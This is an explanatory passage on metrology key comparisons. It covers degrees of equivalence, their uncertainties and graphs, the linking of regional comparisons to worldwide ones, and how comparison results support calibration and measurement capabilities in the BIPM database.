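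To get the new consensus value, Stock and Davidson took the simple mean of the three reference values, which was −14.9 µg. This was 7.9 µg below the 2023 consensus value of −7 µg. CCM's rules allow such changes to be reviewed and, if necessary, limited to 5 µg, so that calibrations don't jump whenever an experiment improves or the list of participants changes. After the review, a CCM task group chose −12 µg. This value has applied since 1 March 2026, the date given in BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2025). Institutes that had followed the 2023 value had to lower the masses of their national standards by 5 µg.

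The mean has a calculated standard uncertainty of only 4.7 µg, but CCM gave the consensus value a standard uncertainty of 20 µg because that is typical of a mature experiment. This figure has stayed the same since 2021, so institutes did not have to revise their published capabilities for the latest change.

CCM thus uses the reference value to show how each experiment compares with the others in one round, and the consensus value to set what institutes pass on to their customers. The limit on changes may even have improved the latest consensus value. Its calculation used the published reference values for 2019 and 2021, which still contain PTB's error. If that error was 15 µg in both years, correcting it would raise those values to about −13.7 and −11.1 µg, and the mean of all three rounds would be −11.8 µg.

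## What does a degree of equivalence tell you?

Suppose the participants find a fault in laboratory E's balance and leave E's result out of the reference value. The results from A, B, C and D then give a KCRV of 10.29 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 0.76 µg. The pilot still calculates a degree of equivalence for all five laboratories.

The *unilateral* degree of equivalence of laboratory i consists of two numbers, the deviation of its value xᵢ from the reference value y and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation:

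dᵢ = xᵢ − y, with U(dᵢ) = 2u(dᵢ)

The *pairwise* or bilateral degree of equivalence compares two laboratories, i and j:

dᵢⱼ = xᵢ − xⱼ, with U(dᵢⱼ) = 2√(u²(xᵢ) + u²(xⱼ))

In 1999 the CIPM defined both forms in words only. The formulas come from Bich and colleagues, and the one for pairs assumes the two laboratories' errors are independent. The CIPM described the pairwise form as the difference between two deviations from the reference value y, but y cancels out: (xᵢ − y) − (xⱼ − y) = xᵢ − xⱼ. For A and E the difference is −8 ± 4.47 µg, whichever method the pilot uses to calculate the KCRV.

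| Laboratory | Deviation (µg) | Expanded uncertainty (µg) | Interval (µg) | Size of deviation ÷ expanded uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.29 | 1.31 | −1.6 to 1.0 | 0.22 |
| B | +0.71 | 3.70 | −3.0 to 4.4 | 0.19 |
| C | −1.29 | 3.70 | −5.0 to 2.4 | 0.35 |
| D | +1.71 | 3.70 | −2.0 to 5.4 | 0.46 |
| E | +7.71 | 4.28 | 3.4 to 12.0 | 1.80 |

### Why contributors have smaller uncertainties

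D and E both reported a standard uncertainty of 2 µg, but E's deviation has the larger uncertainty. E's result was not used to calculate the KCRV, so its error is independent of the KCRV's error and the squares of their standard uncertainties add. The standard uncertainty of E's deviation is therefore √(2² + 0.756²) = 2.14 µg, and doubling it gives 4.28 µg.

A's error, by contrast, is also in the KCRV. If A's balance reads 1 µg too high, the KCRV rises by 0.57 µg, because A has 57% of the weight, and A's deviation grows by only 0.43 µg. CCRI(II) gives a formula that allows for this, where wᵢ is the laboratory's weight in the KCRV:

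u²(dᵢ) = (1 − 2wᵢ)u²(xᵢ) + u²(y)

For E the weight is zero, and the formula gives the plain sum. In a weighted mean, each contributor's weight is u²(y)/u²(xᵢ), so the formula becomes:

u²(dᵢ) = u²(xᵢ) − u²(y)

For A this gives √(1² − 0.756²) = 0.655 µg, or 1.31 µg when doubled.

Subtracting the variances is correct only for the weighted mean. If the pilot had used the simple mean of A to D, the KCRV would have had a standard uncertainty of 0.90 µg, and A would have had a weight of 25%. The general formula then gives an expanded uncertainty of 2.29 µg for A's degree of equivalence. Subtracting the variances would give 0.87 µg, less than half the correct figure.

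### Reading a graph of equivalence

Comparison reports often show these numbers in a *graph of equivalence*. A horizontal line at zero represents the KCRV. Each laboratory has a dot at its deviation and a vertical bar that extends one expanded uncertainty above and below the dot. If the bar crosses zero, the laboratory agrees with the KCRV. In the example, the bars for A to D cross zero, while the bar for E starts 3.4 µg above zero.

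The vertical scale may be in the unit of measurement or in relative terms. BIPM's *APMP.M.P-K1.c*, the database entry for an Asia-Pacific comparison of pressure standards, gives the deviations and their uncertainties in parts per million.

The bars already include the uncertainty of the KCRV, so a reader shouldn't allow for it again. The bars also can't show reliably whether two laboratories agree with each other. D's bar runs from −2.0 to 5.4 µg and E's from 3.4 to 12.0 µg, so they overlap. But D and E differ by 6 µg, which is more than the expanded uncertainty of that difference, 5.66 µg.

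Two laboratories can disagree with each other even when both agree with the KCRV. Suppose four laboratories, each with a standard uncertainty of 2 µg, report 7, 10, 10 and 13 µg, and the KCRV is their mean, 10 µg. The lowest and highest results each differ from the KCRV by 3 µg, which is within the expanded uncertainty of that difference, 3.46 µg, and the set passes the chi-squared test. Yet those two results differ from each other by 6 µg, which is more than the expanded uncertainty of their difference, 5.66 µg.

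The 1999 arrangement describes standards that are consistent with the reference values as "hence" consistent with one another, and BIPM repeated this inference in its 2021 guidelines. CCT rejects the inference for the reason the example illustrates. CCT also warns against reading too much into a single discrepant pair, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of pairs tested. Twelve laboratories form 66 pairs, about three of which would fail at the 5% level by chance even if every uncertainty were right.

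### Deviation from what?

A laboratory with a deviation of zero agrees with the KCRV, but its result may still be wrong. In 1999 the CIPM called the KCRV, in most cases, a "close, but not necessarily the best, approximation to the SI value". It accepted that some participants' values might be closer, and that some chemical measurements were hard to relate to the SI. The 2021 guidelines call every KCRV a close approximation of the true value, without mentioning the SI or the CIPM's earlier caution that a participant might be closer.

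CCT prefers the newer wording because its comparisons use the 1990 temperature scale, which now differs significantly from thermodynamic temperature, the SI quantity. But participants in its own comparisons usually claimed much less. CCT lists eleven comparisons, and in the reports of seven, including CCT-K4, participants played down the meaning of the KCRV. Three other reports contained no statement about its meaning, and CCT-K3 had no KCRV.

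If the KCRV is only a baseline, E's 7.71 µg measures how far E lies from the others. If the KCRV approximates the true value, 7.71 µg also estimates E's error. The second reading fails if A to D share an error. In the magnetic weight example, E's deviation would mostly measure the other laboratories' error.

Toman and Elster, in *Critical Assessment of Current Practice in the Analysis of Key Comparison Data*, argue that the arrangement leaves both the definition and the meaning of the unilateral form ambiguous. Thang and Nguyen (2010), in *Degrees of Equivalence in a Key Comparison*, tried to settle the meaning by comparing three models of a laboratory's error. If laboratories make only random measurement errors, or have biases that average out to zero, the expected deviation of every laboratory is zero. Thang and Nguyen rejected both models because all laboratories would then always count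 as equivalent. They chose the third, in which each laboratory has a fixed bias, bᵢ. The expected deviation is then the laboratory's own bias minus the weighted average of the contributors' biases:

expected dᵢ = bᵢ − (w₁b₁ + … + w_Nb_N)

Their reason for rejecting random biases isn't convincing. CCT recommends a model with random biases, but uses "random" to mean that a bias is unknown, not that it changes from one measurement to the next. A's deviation can therefore still provide information about A's bias, even if the average bias over all conceivable laboratories is zero.

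The formula for fixed biases is still useful. Suppose A has a bias of +4 µg and the other laboratories have none. Given A's weight, this bias raises the KCRV by 2.29 µg, so on average A's deviation is +1.71 µg and every other laboratory's is −2.29 µg. A would look closest to the reference value on the graph, even though it is the only laboratory with a bias.

### Leaving a laboratory out of its own reference value

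To see how much A influences its own deviation, the pilot can recalculate the KCRV without A. The other three contributors give a KCRV of 10.67 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 1.15 µg. A's *leave-one-out* deviation is −0.67 µg, and its expanded uncertainty is 2√(1² + 1.15²) = 3.06 µg. The variances now add because A's error is no longer in the reference value.

Both numbers are 2.33 times as large as before, so A's deviation is still 0.22 times its expanded uncertainty. The original KCRV was 57% A's value and 43% the mean of the others, so A's deviation from it is 43% of A's distance from that mean, and the uncertainty shrinks by the same factor. A dominant laboratory therefore pulls the weighted mean towards itself, but this doesn't make it easier to pass as long as its stated uncertainty is right.

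It does look better on the graph, though. If A had reported 14 µg, it would have narrowly failed, with a deviation of 1.43 ± 1.31 µg. C would have narrowly passed, with −3.57 ± 3.70 µg, even though it would have looked further out. A's leave-one-out deviation would have been 3.33 ± 3.06 µg, which gives a better idea of how far A was from the rest.

The leave-one-out calculation can change the verdict when the pilot adds dark uncertainty. If all five laboratories contribute to the KCRV with dark uncertainty added, the KCRV is 11.88 µg and E's deviation from it is 6.12 µg. E passes if the expanded uncertainty of this deviation includes dark uncertainty (6.44 µg), and fails if it is calculated from the stated uncertainties alone (3.53 µg). CCT would leave dark uncertainty out if the degrees of equivalence are meant to express what each laboratory believes about its own capabilities, and include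 it if they are meant to predict future measurements. The leave-one-out calculation for E needs no dark uncertainty, because A to D agree without it. E's deviation is then 7.71 ± 4.28 µg, and E fails.

Possolo's task group, which had suggested this check, expected leave-one-out values to estimate a laboratory's true difference more realistically. Their uncertainties are simpler to calculate but usually larger, and linking a regional comparison to a worldwide one may become more complicated, so the group didn't want leave-one-out values to replace the conventional ones. Using them as a check seems sensible, particularly when one laboratory has more than half the weight or the pilot has added dark uncertainty.

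### How much a pass proves

Metrologists often reduce a degree of equivalence to the *normalised error*, the ratio in the last column of the first table. A laboratory passes if the ratio is no more than 1, so a large stated uncertainty makes passing easier, whether or not that uncertainty is inflated.

An unstable travelling standard can have the same effect on everyone. Suppose the weight picks up and loses dirt on the journey, which adds an independent standard uncertainty of 6 µg to each result. The KCRV calculated from A to D's results becomes 10.49 µg, and E's deviation becomes 7.5 ± 14.1 µg. E now passes comfortably because the comparison can no longer detect an error of that size.

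*Evaluating Inter-laboratory Comparison Data* (Frahm and Wright, 2022) gives two examples of this. In one comparison of liquid flow standards, the travelling turbine meter drifted by up to 0.23% between 2009 and 2012. Two laboratories that claimed uncertainties of 0.03% or less passed clearly, although the meter was too unstable to confirm such claims. In a later key comparison, every laboratory passed when tested with a turbine meter that turned out to be sensitive to swirl in the incoming liquid. The meter's uncertainty was up to 12 times that of a participant's own flow standard. The participants had also measured a second, better meter.

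Poor repeatability can also improve a laboratory's score. Frahm and Wright recalculated one laboratory's normalised error as if the scatter of its repeated measurements were twice as large. It fell from 1.03, which they had counted as a pass although it is just over the limit, to 0.79.

Their remedy is a third verdict, "inconclusive". One version combines the uncertainty from the travelling standard with the uncertainty from the scatter of the laboratory's readings, and divides the result by the uncertainty of the laboratory's own standard. If the ratio is above 2, the comparison is inconclusive for that laboratory. For E and the dirty weight, the ratio is at least 6/2 = 3.

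Frahm and Wright prefer another version, which takes account of where the result lies. They calculate how much of the KCRV's probability distribution falls inside the laboratory's 95% interval, which is based on the uncertainty of its standard alone. If less than 35% does, the result is inconclusive. One laboratory passed the simpler checks, with a normalised error of 0.77 and a ratio of 1.68, but its deviation was 2.7 times its standard's uncertainty, and only 22% of the distribution fell inside its interval. Another laboratory's ratio of 2.19 was slightly too high for the simpler version, but its result was so close to the KCRV that 93% of the distribution fell inside its interval.

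A committee could reasonably choose limits other than the suggested 2 and 35%. Some check of this kind is worth having, because without one a pass in a nearly useless comparison looks the same as a pass in a demanding one.

### A pass, a number or a probability

Two results can differ by more than their uncertainties allow and still agree closely enough for every practical purpose, so a customer needs to know more than whether a result passed. CCT therefore calls results inconsistent only if the difference is also *substantively* significant, meaning large enough to affect the comparability of measurements in practice. The committee has to decide how large that is.

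Equivalence can also mean a single number, the limit within which two laboratories agree with 95% probability. The calculation uses a bell curve centred on the observed difference, with the combined standard uncertainty as its standard deviation. The limit is the distance on either side of zero that encloses 95% of the area under the curve. It is 4.8 µg for A and B, and 11.7 µg for A and E.

One can also choose a limit first and calculate the probability of agreement within it. A and B pass the usual test, but the probability that they agree within 3 µg is only about 78%. A and E fail the test, but they almost certainly agree within 15 µg. A customer who can tolerate a difference of 15 µg could therefore use either A or E, while one who needs agreement within 3 µg couldn't rely on A and B being interchangeable.

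*Comparison of ITS-90 realizations from 13 K to 273 K* (Imbraguglio, Steur and Sparasci, 2020) reported such 95% limits for the Italian and French institutes, which calibrated the same platinum thermometer at eight temperatures. The institutes agreed within their combined standard uncertainties at all eight, so a pass/fail test on that criterion would not have shown how much the limits differed between temperatures. Calculated from the uncertainties the institutes claim in the KCDB, the limits were between 0.78 and 1.63 mK at the six temperatures where each institute used its own triple-point cells, which hold a pure substance as solid, liquid and gas at once. At the other two, near 17 and 20 K, both institutes relied on previously calibrated thermometers, and the limits were about 9 mK.

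The absolute figures look too cautious. At the triple point of water, the difference was zero and the combined standard uncertainty was 0.20 mK, so a normal distribution gives a 95% limit of 0.39 mK. The published limit is 0.78 mK because the formula Imbraguglio and colleagues used includes an extra factor of about 2.

### What became of the pairwise values

In 1999 the CIPM wanted the KCDB to include the degrees of equivalence between all pairs of participants, alongside the unilateral ones. The committee for ionizing radiation decided in 2011 that it no longer needed to publish the pairwise values if it explained how to calculate them. By 2021 the BIPM's general guidelines no longer mentioned them, although an earlier draft had. The guidelines now call for only one degree of equivalence per institute for each measurand. Possolo's group proposed letting each committee decide whether to bring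 the pairwise values back, but this failed along with the rest of the group's revision. CCT still defines them in its 2026 guide and explains how to calculate them without a KCRV.

There are practical reasons to leave out the pairwise degrees of equivalence. A comparison with 12 participants and ten measurement points has 120 unilateral values and 660 pairwise ones, and few readers will want most of the pairwise values. In the simplest comparisons, readers can calculate a pairwise value from the two reported results.

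But it's easy to get the uncertainty wrong. A reader who has only the graph might combine the bars for A and D and get √(1.31² + 3.70²) = 3.93 µg. The correct figure is 4.47 µg, because each laboratory's share in the KCRV makes its bar shorter than its own uncertainty. In more complicated comparisons, the two reported uncertainties aren't enough either. CCT gives the example of two laboratories that send different thermometers to the pilot. The calculation then has to include the drift of both thermometers and the scatter of the pilot's measurements, but leave out any error in those measurements that affects both laboratories equally.

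The pairwise value is also the one that the FAA inspector with the German pressure gauge needs, because it compares PTB's standard with NIST's. It probably isn't necessary to publish every pair. It would be enough to publish the reported values, their uncertainties and any errors that the participants share, in a form that lets a reader calculate the value for any pair correctly. The radiation committee requires only an explanation of the method, which is enough only if the reader can also find the numbers to put into it.

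## How are regional comparisons linked to the worldwide ones?

The FAA inspector can compare PTB's pressure standard with NIST's because both institutes measured the same piston. Most pairs of institutes have no shared measurement of this kind, because most NMIs never take part in a CIPM key comparison. BIPM reserves these comparisons for member states of the Metre Convention, and normally for institutes that belong to the Consultative Committee. Associates can join only in exceptional cases.

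Cox and Shirono (2023) point out that worldwide traceability needs more than the CIPM comparisons. Institutes that don't take part in those join regional key comparisons, which are open to every member of the region and to guests from outside it. A regional comparison uses its own travelling standard and produces its own reference value. A few *linking laboratories* take part in both the regional and the CIPM comparison, which connects the two.

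Linking extends coverage to more institutes. Fifteen institutes took part in CCEM-K2, the worldwide comparison of 10-megaohm resistors, and three linked comparisons bring the total to 42, according to BIPM's database entry *CCEM-K2, EUROMET.EM-K2, EURAMET.EM-K2.1 and APMP.EM-K2*.

The general rules require regional comparisons to be linked to CIPM comparisons and recommend using at least two linking laboratories. The regional protocol should follow the CIPM protocol and state the linking method in advance. Regional results never alter the KCRV. A degree of equivalence has the same status whether it comes from a regional or a CIPM comparison. A linking laboratory keeps its degree of equivalence from the original CIPM comparison.

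### The simplest link

Suppose laboratory A, from the comparison of the travelling weight, also takes part in a regional comparison of a different weight. A reports that this weight is 50.5 µg above nominal. Laboratory R, which was not in the first comparison, reports 54.0 µg with a standard uncertainty of 2 µg.

R's result is 3.5 µg higher than A's. If both laboratories behave the same way with the first weight, R would have reported 13.5 µg for it, since A reported 10 µg. R's deviation from the KCRV is therefore its difference from A plus A's own deviation. With primes for the regional results:

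d_R = (x′_R − x′_A) + (x_A − y) = (54.0 − 50.5) + (10 − 10.29) = 3.21 µg

The uncertainty depends on how much of A's error is the same in both comparisons. A's standard uncertainty is 1 µg. Suppose 0.3 µg of this is random error, which differs each time, and the remaining √(1² − 0.3²) = 0.95 µg is constant, for instance an error in A's own mass standard. The constant error raises or lowers x′_A and x_A equally, so it cancels. What remains is R's uncertainty, A's two random errors and the uncertainty of the KCRV. A small correction is also necessary, because A's random error in the first comparison is part of the KCRV, with a weight of 57%:

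u²(d_R) = 2² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.756² − 2 × 0.571 × 0.3² = 4.65

The expanded uncertainty is 2√4.65 = 4.31 µg. Laboratory E, which had the same standard uncertainty as R and did not contribute to the KCRV, had 4.28 µg from the original comparison, so the link added only about 0.03 µg.

If the pilot instead treats A's two results as independent, the constant error no longer cancels. The expanded uncertainty becomes 2√(2² + 1² + 0.655²) = 4.66 µg, where 0.655 µg is the standard uncertainty of A's deviation.

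### Why stability matters more than accuracy

Even E, with its faulty balance, could provide a good link. E reported 8 µg more than A for the first weight. If the fault has not changed, E will report 58.5 µg for the regional weight, and R's deviation will be (54.0 − 58.5) + 7.71 = 3.21 µg, as before.

Now suppose E repairs the balance between the two comparisons and correctly reports 50.5 µg for the regional weight. R's deviation becomes 3.5 + 7.71 = 11.21 µg. Although E is now more accurate, the calculated deviation of every laboratory linked through it is 8 µg from its correct value.

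CCPR's *Guidelines for RMO PR Key Comparisons* (2014) therefore call for linking laboratories with small random errors and a scale that stays stable between the comparisons. They also add an uncertainty term for possible changes in the scale, which the pilot may set to zero if the interval is short or the laboratory has other evidence of stability. If the possible shift in A's scale had a standard uncertainty of 1 µg, R's expanded uncertainty would rise from 4.31 to 4.75 µg.

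A stable laboratory can still have different errors with different objects. During weighing, air buoys up a bulkier weight more, so an error in A's value for air density has more effect if the regional weight has a larger volume. Such an error would not cancel completely, even if A had changed nothing. CCPR therefore calls for the same or similar types of travelling standard in both comparisons.

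Chains can also grow. In photometry, participants exchange standards with the pilot, P, and may never measure the same lamp as the linking laboratory. If P was not in the worldwide comparison either, the calculation has an extra step:

d_R = (R's difference from P) + (P's difference from A) + d_A

The result now depends on two of P's measurements. If each has a random error of 0.5 µg, R's expanded uncertainty rises to 4.54 µg. If a laboratory later joins through R, its result will also be affected by R's random errors and by any change R has made to its equipment in the meantime.

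Serving as a link is extra work for a laboratory that already has its result. CCPR requires every participant in a worldwide comparison to serve as a link for its own region at least once per round, if asked.

### Using several links

Suppose C, another laboratory from the first comparison, reports 50.1 µg for the regional weight. Linked through C, R's deviation is 3.9 − 1.29 = 2.61 µg. If C's random errors are 0.6 µg, twice as large as A's, C's result should count a quarter as much as A's. The combined deviation is then 0.8 × 3.21 + 0.2 × 2.61 = 3.09 µg.

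The second link reduces R's expanded uncertainty only from 4.31 to 4.30 µg, because most of that uncertainty comes from R itself. The link is mainly useful as a check. The two links differ by 0.6 µg, and the random errors alone give that difference a standard uncertainty of 0.95 µg, so there is no sign that A or C has changed. Nobody could have detected the repaired balance from the results with E as the only link. With two links, the pilot would see a disagreement but might not know which laboratory had changed, which is a good reason to have three.

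Pilots often average the links in a slightly different way. Thomas explains in *The BIPM key comparison database (KCDB)* that each linking laboratory has two deviations, one from the KCRV and one from the regional reference value. The difference between them estimates the offset between the two reference values. The pilot takes a weighted mean of these estimates and adds it to the deviation of every laboratory that took part only in the regional comparison. This method assumes that the linking laboratories perform about equally well in both comparisons, and its usual uncertainty formula treats each laboratory's two results as independent.

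One way to avoid the second assumption is to ask the laboratories. In the European capacitance comparison EUROMET.EM-K4, seven laboratories that had taken part in both comparisons had to say whether their results should be used for the link and, if so, how reproducible their measurements had been in the years between. Six agreed, and the link added an expanded uncertainty of only 0.02 parts per million (ppm), small compared with the participants' own uncertainties. A laboratory knows best whether it has changed its equipment, but if it can see the results before it answers, it can also decline because it did badly.

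*Generalised least squares* puts all the results from both comparisons into one set of equations. The unknowns are the value of each travelling standard and the bias of each laboratory, and a linking laboratory has the same bias in both comparisons. The calculation finds the values that best fit the results, using a table of covariances to allow for shared errors. Thomas reports that it linked an Asia-Pacific comparison of 1 kg steel weights to the worldwide one. The method uses the data more fully than averaging does, but it needs the covariances as input, and errors in them make the calculated uncertainties wrong.

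Bayesian methods can also estimate errors that no laboratory declared, known as dark uncertainty. *Linking CIPM and RMO Comparisons* (Bodnar and Possolo, 2025) applied three methods to data from a comparison of steel weights between 500 mg and 5 kg: a simple approach, weighted least squares, and a Bayesian model that assumes each laboratory's effect is the same in both comparisons. The Bayesian model, which allowed for dark uncertainty in either comparison, gave the smallest uncertainties and the deviations closest to zero. These results do not by themselves show that it is more accurate, because models of this type treat the laboratories' effects as draws from one distribution and so tend to pull them towards its centre. The model's main assumption also fails if a laboratory has changed its method between the comparisons, because its effect is then no longer the same in both.

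Some fields barely need a statistical link. In many gas comparisons, the pilot prepares each cylinder by weighing its ingredients, so every participant has a reference value from the start. If the nominal concentrations match and the laboratories that took part in both comparisons did similarly well in each, all the deviations can go on one graph without correction. In radioactivity, a regional pilot can send one of its samples to the BIPM, which measures it on the same very stable equipment it uses for the worldwide comparison.

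### A link between resistance comparisons

*RMO Key Comparison EUROMET.EM-K2* (Jeckelmann and Zeier, 2010) reports how Europe linked its measurements of 10-megaohm and 1-gigaohm resistors to CCEM-K2. The resistors circulated in two loops between 2005 and 2007, with the Swiss institute, METAS, as the pilot. Three of the 10-megaohm resistors had already circulated in CCEM-K2, but they could not carry the reference value themselves. NIST's measurements of one of them had risen by about 17 ppm between 1996 and 2000.

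Five institutes linked the results at 10 megaohms. The table shows their deviations in ppm, with expanded uncertainties. The weights follow from these uncertainties.

| Linking laboratory | Deviation in CCEM-K2 | Deviation in EUROMET.EM-K2 | Difference | Weight in the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METAS (Switzerland) | 0.7 ± 2.1 | 0.49 ± 0.57 | 0.21 | 55% |
| PTB (Germany) | 0.0 ± 5.0 | −0.62 ± 0.69 | 0.62 | 10% |
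| VSL (Netherlands) | 0.6 ± 6.4 | −0.50 ± 2.16 | 1.10 | 6% |
| NPL (UK) | −0.3 ± 2.3 | −1.36 ± 3.48 | 1.06 | 15% |
| VNIIM (Russia) | −0.1 ± 2.8 | −1.07 ± 3.20 | 0.97 | 14% |

The weighted mean of the differences is 0.54 ppm, with a standard uncertainty of 0.81 ppm. The Slovenian institute, SIQ, had a deviation of 1.31 ± 1.45 ppm in the European comparison. Adding the 0.54 ppm correction gives 1.8 ± 2.2 ppm relative to the KCRV.

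SIQ's uncertainty grew by half because the worldwide comparison was less precise than the regional one. Jeckelmann and Zeier ignored the correlations between each laboratory's two results, since finding them would have meant revisiting the details of both analyses. That seems reasonable, because many laboratories had improved or changed their equipment between the two comparisons, and a change of equipment makes the results closer to independent. Jeckelmann and Zeier still called the linking procedure "questionable" and its results provisional.

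The link can also hide a disagreement within the region. SIQ and the Lithuanian institute differed by 2.1 ± 1.9 ppm in the European comparison, so they disagreed slightly. Their deviations from the KCRV are 1.8 ± 2.2 and −0.3 ± 2.0 ppm. A reader who combined these two values would get 2.1 ± 3.0 ppm and conclude that the institutes agreed. Both values include the same uncertainty from the link, which cancels when one compares the two institutes directly. Jeckelmann and Zeier therefore kept the original regional values for pairs within the region.

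At 1 gigaohm the correction was −1.43 ppm, with a standard uncertainty of 2.97 ppm. VSL's result was 32.3 ppm below the KCRV in CCEM-K2 but 2.5 ppm above the regional reference value about seven years later. This shift of almost 35 ppm had little effect on the correction, because VSL's expanded uncertainty in CCEM-K2 was 36.3 ppm and its result had only about 3% of the weight. If VSL had been the only link, the shift would have changed every other European result by almost 35 ppm.

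Linking laboratories keep their original degree of equivalence, so BIPM lists VSL at −32.3 ± 36.3 ppm in this family of comparisons and leaves out the newer result of 2.5 ± 3.4 ppm. The Australian and South African institutes also took part twice, in CCEM-K2 and in the later Asia-Pacific comparison, but they were not links in the second, so the entry shows both of their results. South Africa's expanded uncertainty at 1 gigaohm fell from 581 to 9.2 ppm. The rule is meant to keep the reference value fixed, but it also makes a linking laboratory's record look out of date.

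The gaps between comparisons can be even longer. Measurements for CCEM-K2 ended in March 2000, and those for the Asia-Pacific comparison linked to it ended in July 2014. New Zealand's institute, one of the links between the two, had made its CCEM-K2 measurements in January 1998. A smaller European comparison in 2010 and 2011 used METAS as its only link, and METAS had made its CCEM-K2 measurements in August 1998.

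Jeckelmann and Zeier expected to replace their provisional link after a new worldwide comparison. Twelve institutes took part in that comparison, but its final report, *CCEM-K2.2012 Key Comparison of Resistance Standards* (Sanchez and Wendler, 2020), appeared almost 13 years after the last European measurement. The database entry for the older family of comparisons still shows the European results relative to the KCRV from CCEM-K2.

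### The length committee's alternative

The length committee, CCL, has dropped the two-level arrangement for some of its comparisons. Meli and Thalmann (2020) explain in *Comparison scheme applied in dimensional metrology* that comparisons of gauge blocks and similar objects test measuring techniques, whose uncertainties are several orders of magnitude larger than that of the metre itself. Part of a laboratory's error depends on the particular object, and not every laboratory can correct for it. An offset calculated from one set of blocks may therefore be wrong for another.

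They also object that passing the KCRV's uncertainty down to the regions undermines the equal status of regional results. Good laboratories then try to join the worldwide comparison, making it too large. The European resistance results support this objection, since the link alone added an expanded uncertainty of 1.6 ppm, which was larger than the original uncertainties of several of the best participants.

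Under the alternative scheme, the regions organise all the comparisons and admit laboratories from other regions. Any two comparisons should have at least two competent laboratories in common. Each comparison has its own reference value, and there is no overall KCRV. A CCL working group coordinates the timing and ensures the comparisons can be linked. The scheme can reduce the number of comparisons and lets a laboratory join the next suitable one.

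CCL accepts three ways of linking. *Numerical* linking is the conventional method, used when the object matters little. In *visual* linking, the pilot plots the deviations from both comparisons on one graph, and the comparisons count as linked if the common participants agree with the reference value in each. *Distributed* linking calculates both reference values together, without treating either comparison as primary.

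Krystek and Bosse (2015) worked out a version of distributed linking in *A Bayesian approach to the linking of key comparisons*. If a linking laboratory's errors are similar for both objects, and the other results for the first object suggest that the laboratory measures too high, the calculation allows for this in the second comparison as well. The method assumes stable objects, Gaussian errors, independent laboratories and known covariances between each linking laboratory's two results.

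The last assumption was a problem in their own example. It used one 100 mm gauge block from the worldwide comparison CCL-K1 and another from a comparison in the Americas. Three institutes had measured both blocks, but the reports gave no covariances. Krystek and Bosse set the covariances to zero, although they knew this was wrong. Their formulas then reduce to two separate weighted means, and the common participants no longer link the two reference values. The method also conflicts with the general rules when one comparison is already finished, because later regional results would change its KCRV.

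Visual linking avoids these calculations but is much less exact. Suppose A is 1.3 µg above the reference value in one comparison and 1.3 µg below it in another, each time just within its expanded uncertainty. The graph would count as a link, although the two reference values differ by 2.6 µg relative to A's results. A numerical link would correct for that difference and include the correction's uncertainty.

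The CIPM questioned whether the scheme complied with the arrangement, and Meli and Thalmann wrote their document partly to get the scheme accepted. They argue that the conventional scheme is also idealised, since years often pass between a worldwide comparison and the regional ones. Their case is strong for gauge blocks, where a precise correction could be meaningless. But under BIPM's 2021 rules, the final report should still give the uncertainty of the link, which a graph alone doesn't provide.

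## How does a comparison result lead to a recognised certificate?

PTB's result in the pressure comparison shows how well the institute measured one travelling piston. The laboratory that calibrated the German altimeter gauge had sent PTB a different instrument. Other institutes recognise PTB's certificate for that instrument only if PTB has a published calibration and measurement capability (CMC) that covers the work.

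A CMC states a quantity, a range and an uncertainty that an institute offers to ordinary customers. Under BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024), the institute should have a documented procedure and an uncertainty budget, perform the measurement regularly and offer it to everyone. Some institutes can offer better measurements to a few customers, for research or reasons of national policy. These "special" calibrations are outside the arrangement, and their certificates can't carry its logo.

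### Reading a database entry

Bojkovski (2026), in *CCT WG-CMC Meeting*, listed the following NIST entry, whose code is SIM-T-US-0000065H-1.

| Part of the entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SIM | Region: the Inter-American Metrology System |
| T | Field: thermometry |
| US | Country |
| 0000065H | Unique identifier of the claim |
| 1 | Version |
| NIST/33310C | NIST's own code for the service |
| Long-stem SPRTs including HTSPRTs | Service: calibrating standard platinum resistance thermometers, including high-temperature ones |
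| 2023-12-21 | Date of the last update |

A published entry gives the measurand, the range, the method or instrument, and the expanded uncertainty. For example, the Dutch institute, VSL, claims an expanded uncertainty of 0.9 mK at the freezing point of zinc, about 419.5 °C. In May 2026 the public could not see this entry because it was one of 33 thermometry claims temporarily withdrawn.

The uncertainty may be a single value, a formula, a table or a range. The reader interpolates within a range, so a claim of 1 to 4 Pa for pressures from 10 to 110 kPa means 2.5 Pa at 60 kPa. Chemistry entries are harder to read because, according to BIPM's *CCQM KCWG Report to CCQM* (2026), institutes use two conventions for stating the uncertainty, in roughly equal numbers, and the entry doesn't show which one applies.

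The published uncertainty is the best a customer can routinely expect, because it assumes the customer's instrument is the best existing one of its kind. Suppose an institute claims an uncertainty of 2 Pa, and the scatter of a customer's instrument contributes 6 Pa. The certificate should then state √(2² + 6²) = 6.3 Pa. The arrangement would not cover a certificate stating 1 Pa, because the reviewers approved nothing smaller than 2 Pa.

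### What supports a claim

Henson lists three supports for a CMC: comparison results, a quality system and peer review of the claim. A comparison shows how well an institute measured on one occasion, when it knew others would see the result. The quality system should ensure that the institute measures equally well for a customer on an ordinary day. It includes written procedures, records and internal checks, and normally has to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for calibration and testing laboratories. Peer reviewers then judge whether the evidence justifies the claimed range and uncertainty.

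The *Guidelines for the monitoring and reporting of the operation of quality systems* note that the arrangement doesn't specify how institutes should review each other's quality systems. The regions therefore do it differently. In the Asia-Pacific region, where most of the institutes' laboratories are also accredited, the regional organization and the accreditors choose assessors jointly and use the same evidence. The African regional organization reviews each system every five years, according to BIPM's *Report of the 47th Meeting of the JCRB* (2024).

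An institute also has to show where the value of its standard comes from. If it doesn't realise the unit itself, it needs a calibration from the BIPM or from another institute with a suitable published CMC, so one institute's claim can depend on another's.

Sometimes no suitable comparison exists, as with NIST's standard for flashing light. BIPM calls comparisons the ideal evidence but also accepts publications, reports from visiting experts, active participation in regional projects, and other evidence the Consultative Committee has agreed to. A pilot study, which institutes use to try out a new field or train staff, is not normally enough by itself. If an institute offers no acceptable support, BIPM instructs the reviewer, in a checklist, to stop and return the claim.

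These alternatives can show that the staff understand their method and apply it carefully, but they are less likely than a comparison to reveal an error that nobody has thought of.

### How far the light shines

In August 2021 the database contained 25,887 CMCs but only 1,735 comparisons (Picard, Maniguet and Werhahn, 2021, *Report on the KCDB to the 44th Meeting of the JCRB*), so one comparison has to support many services. The protocol's statement of "how far the light shines" lists those services or gives criteria for identifying them.

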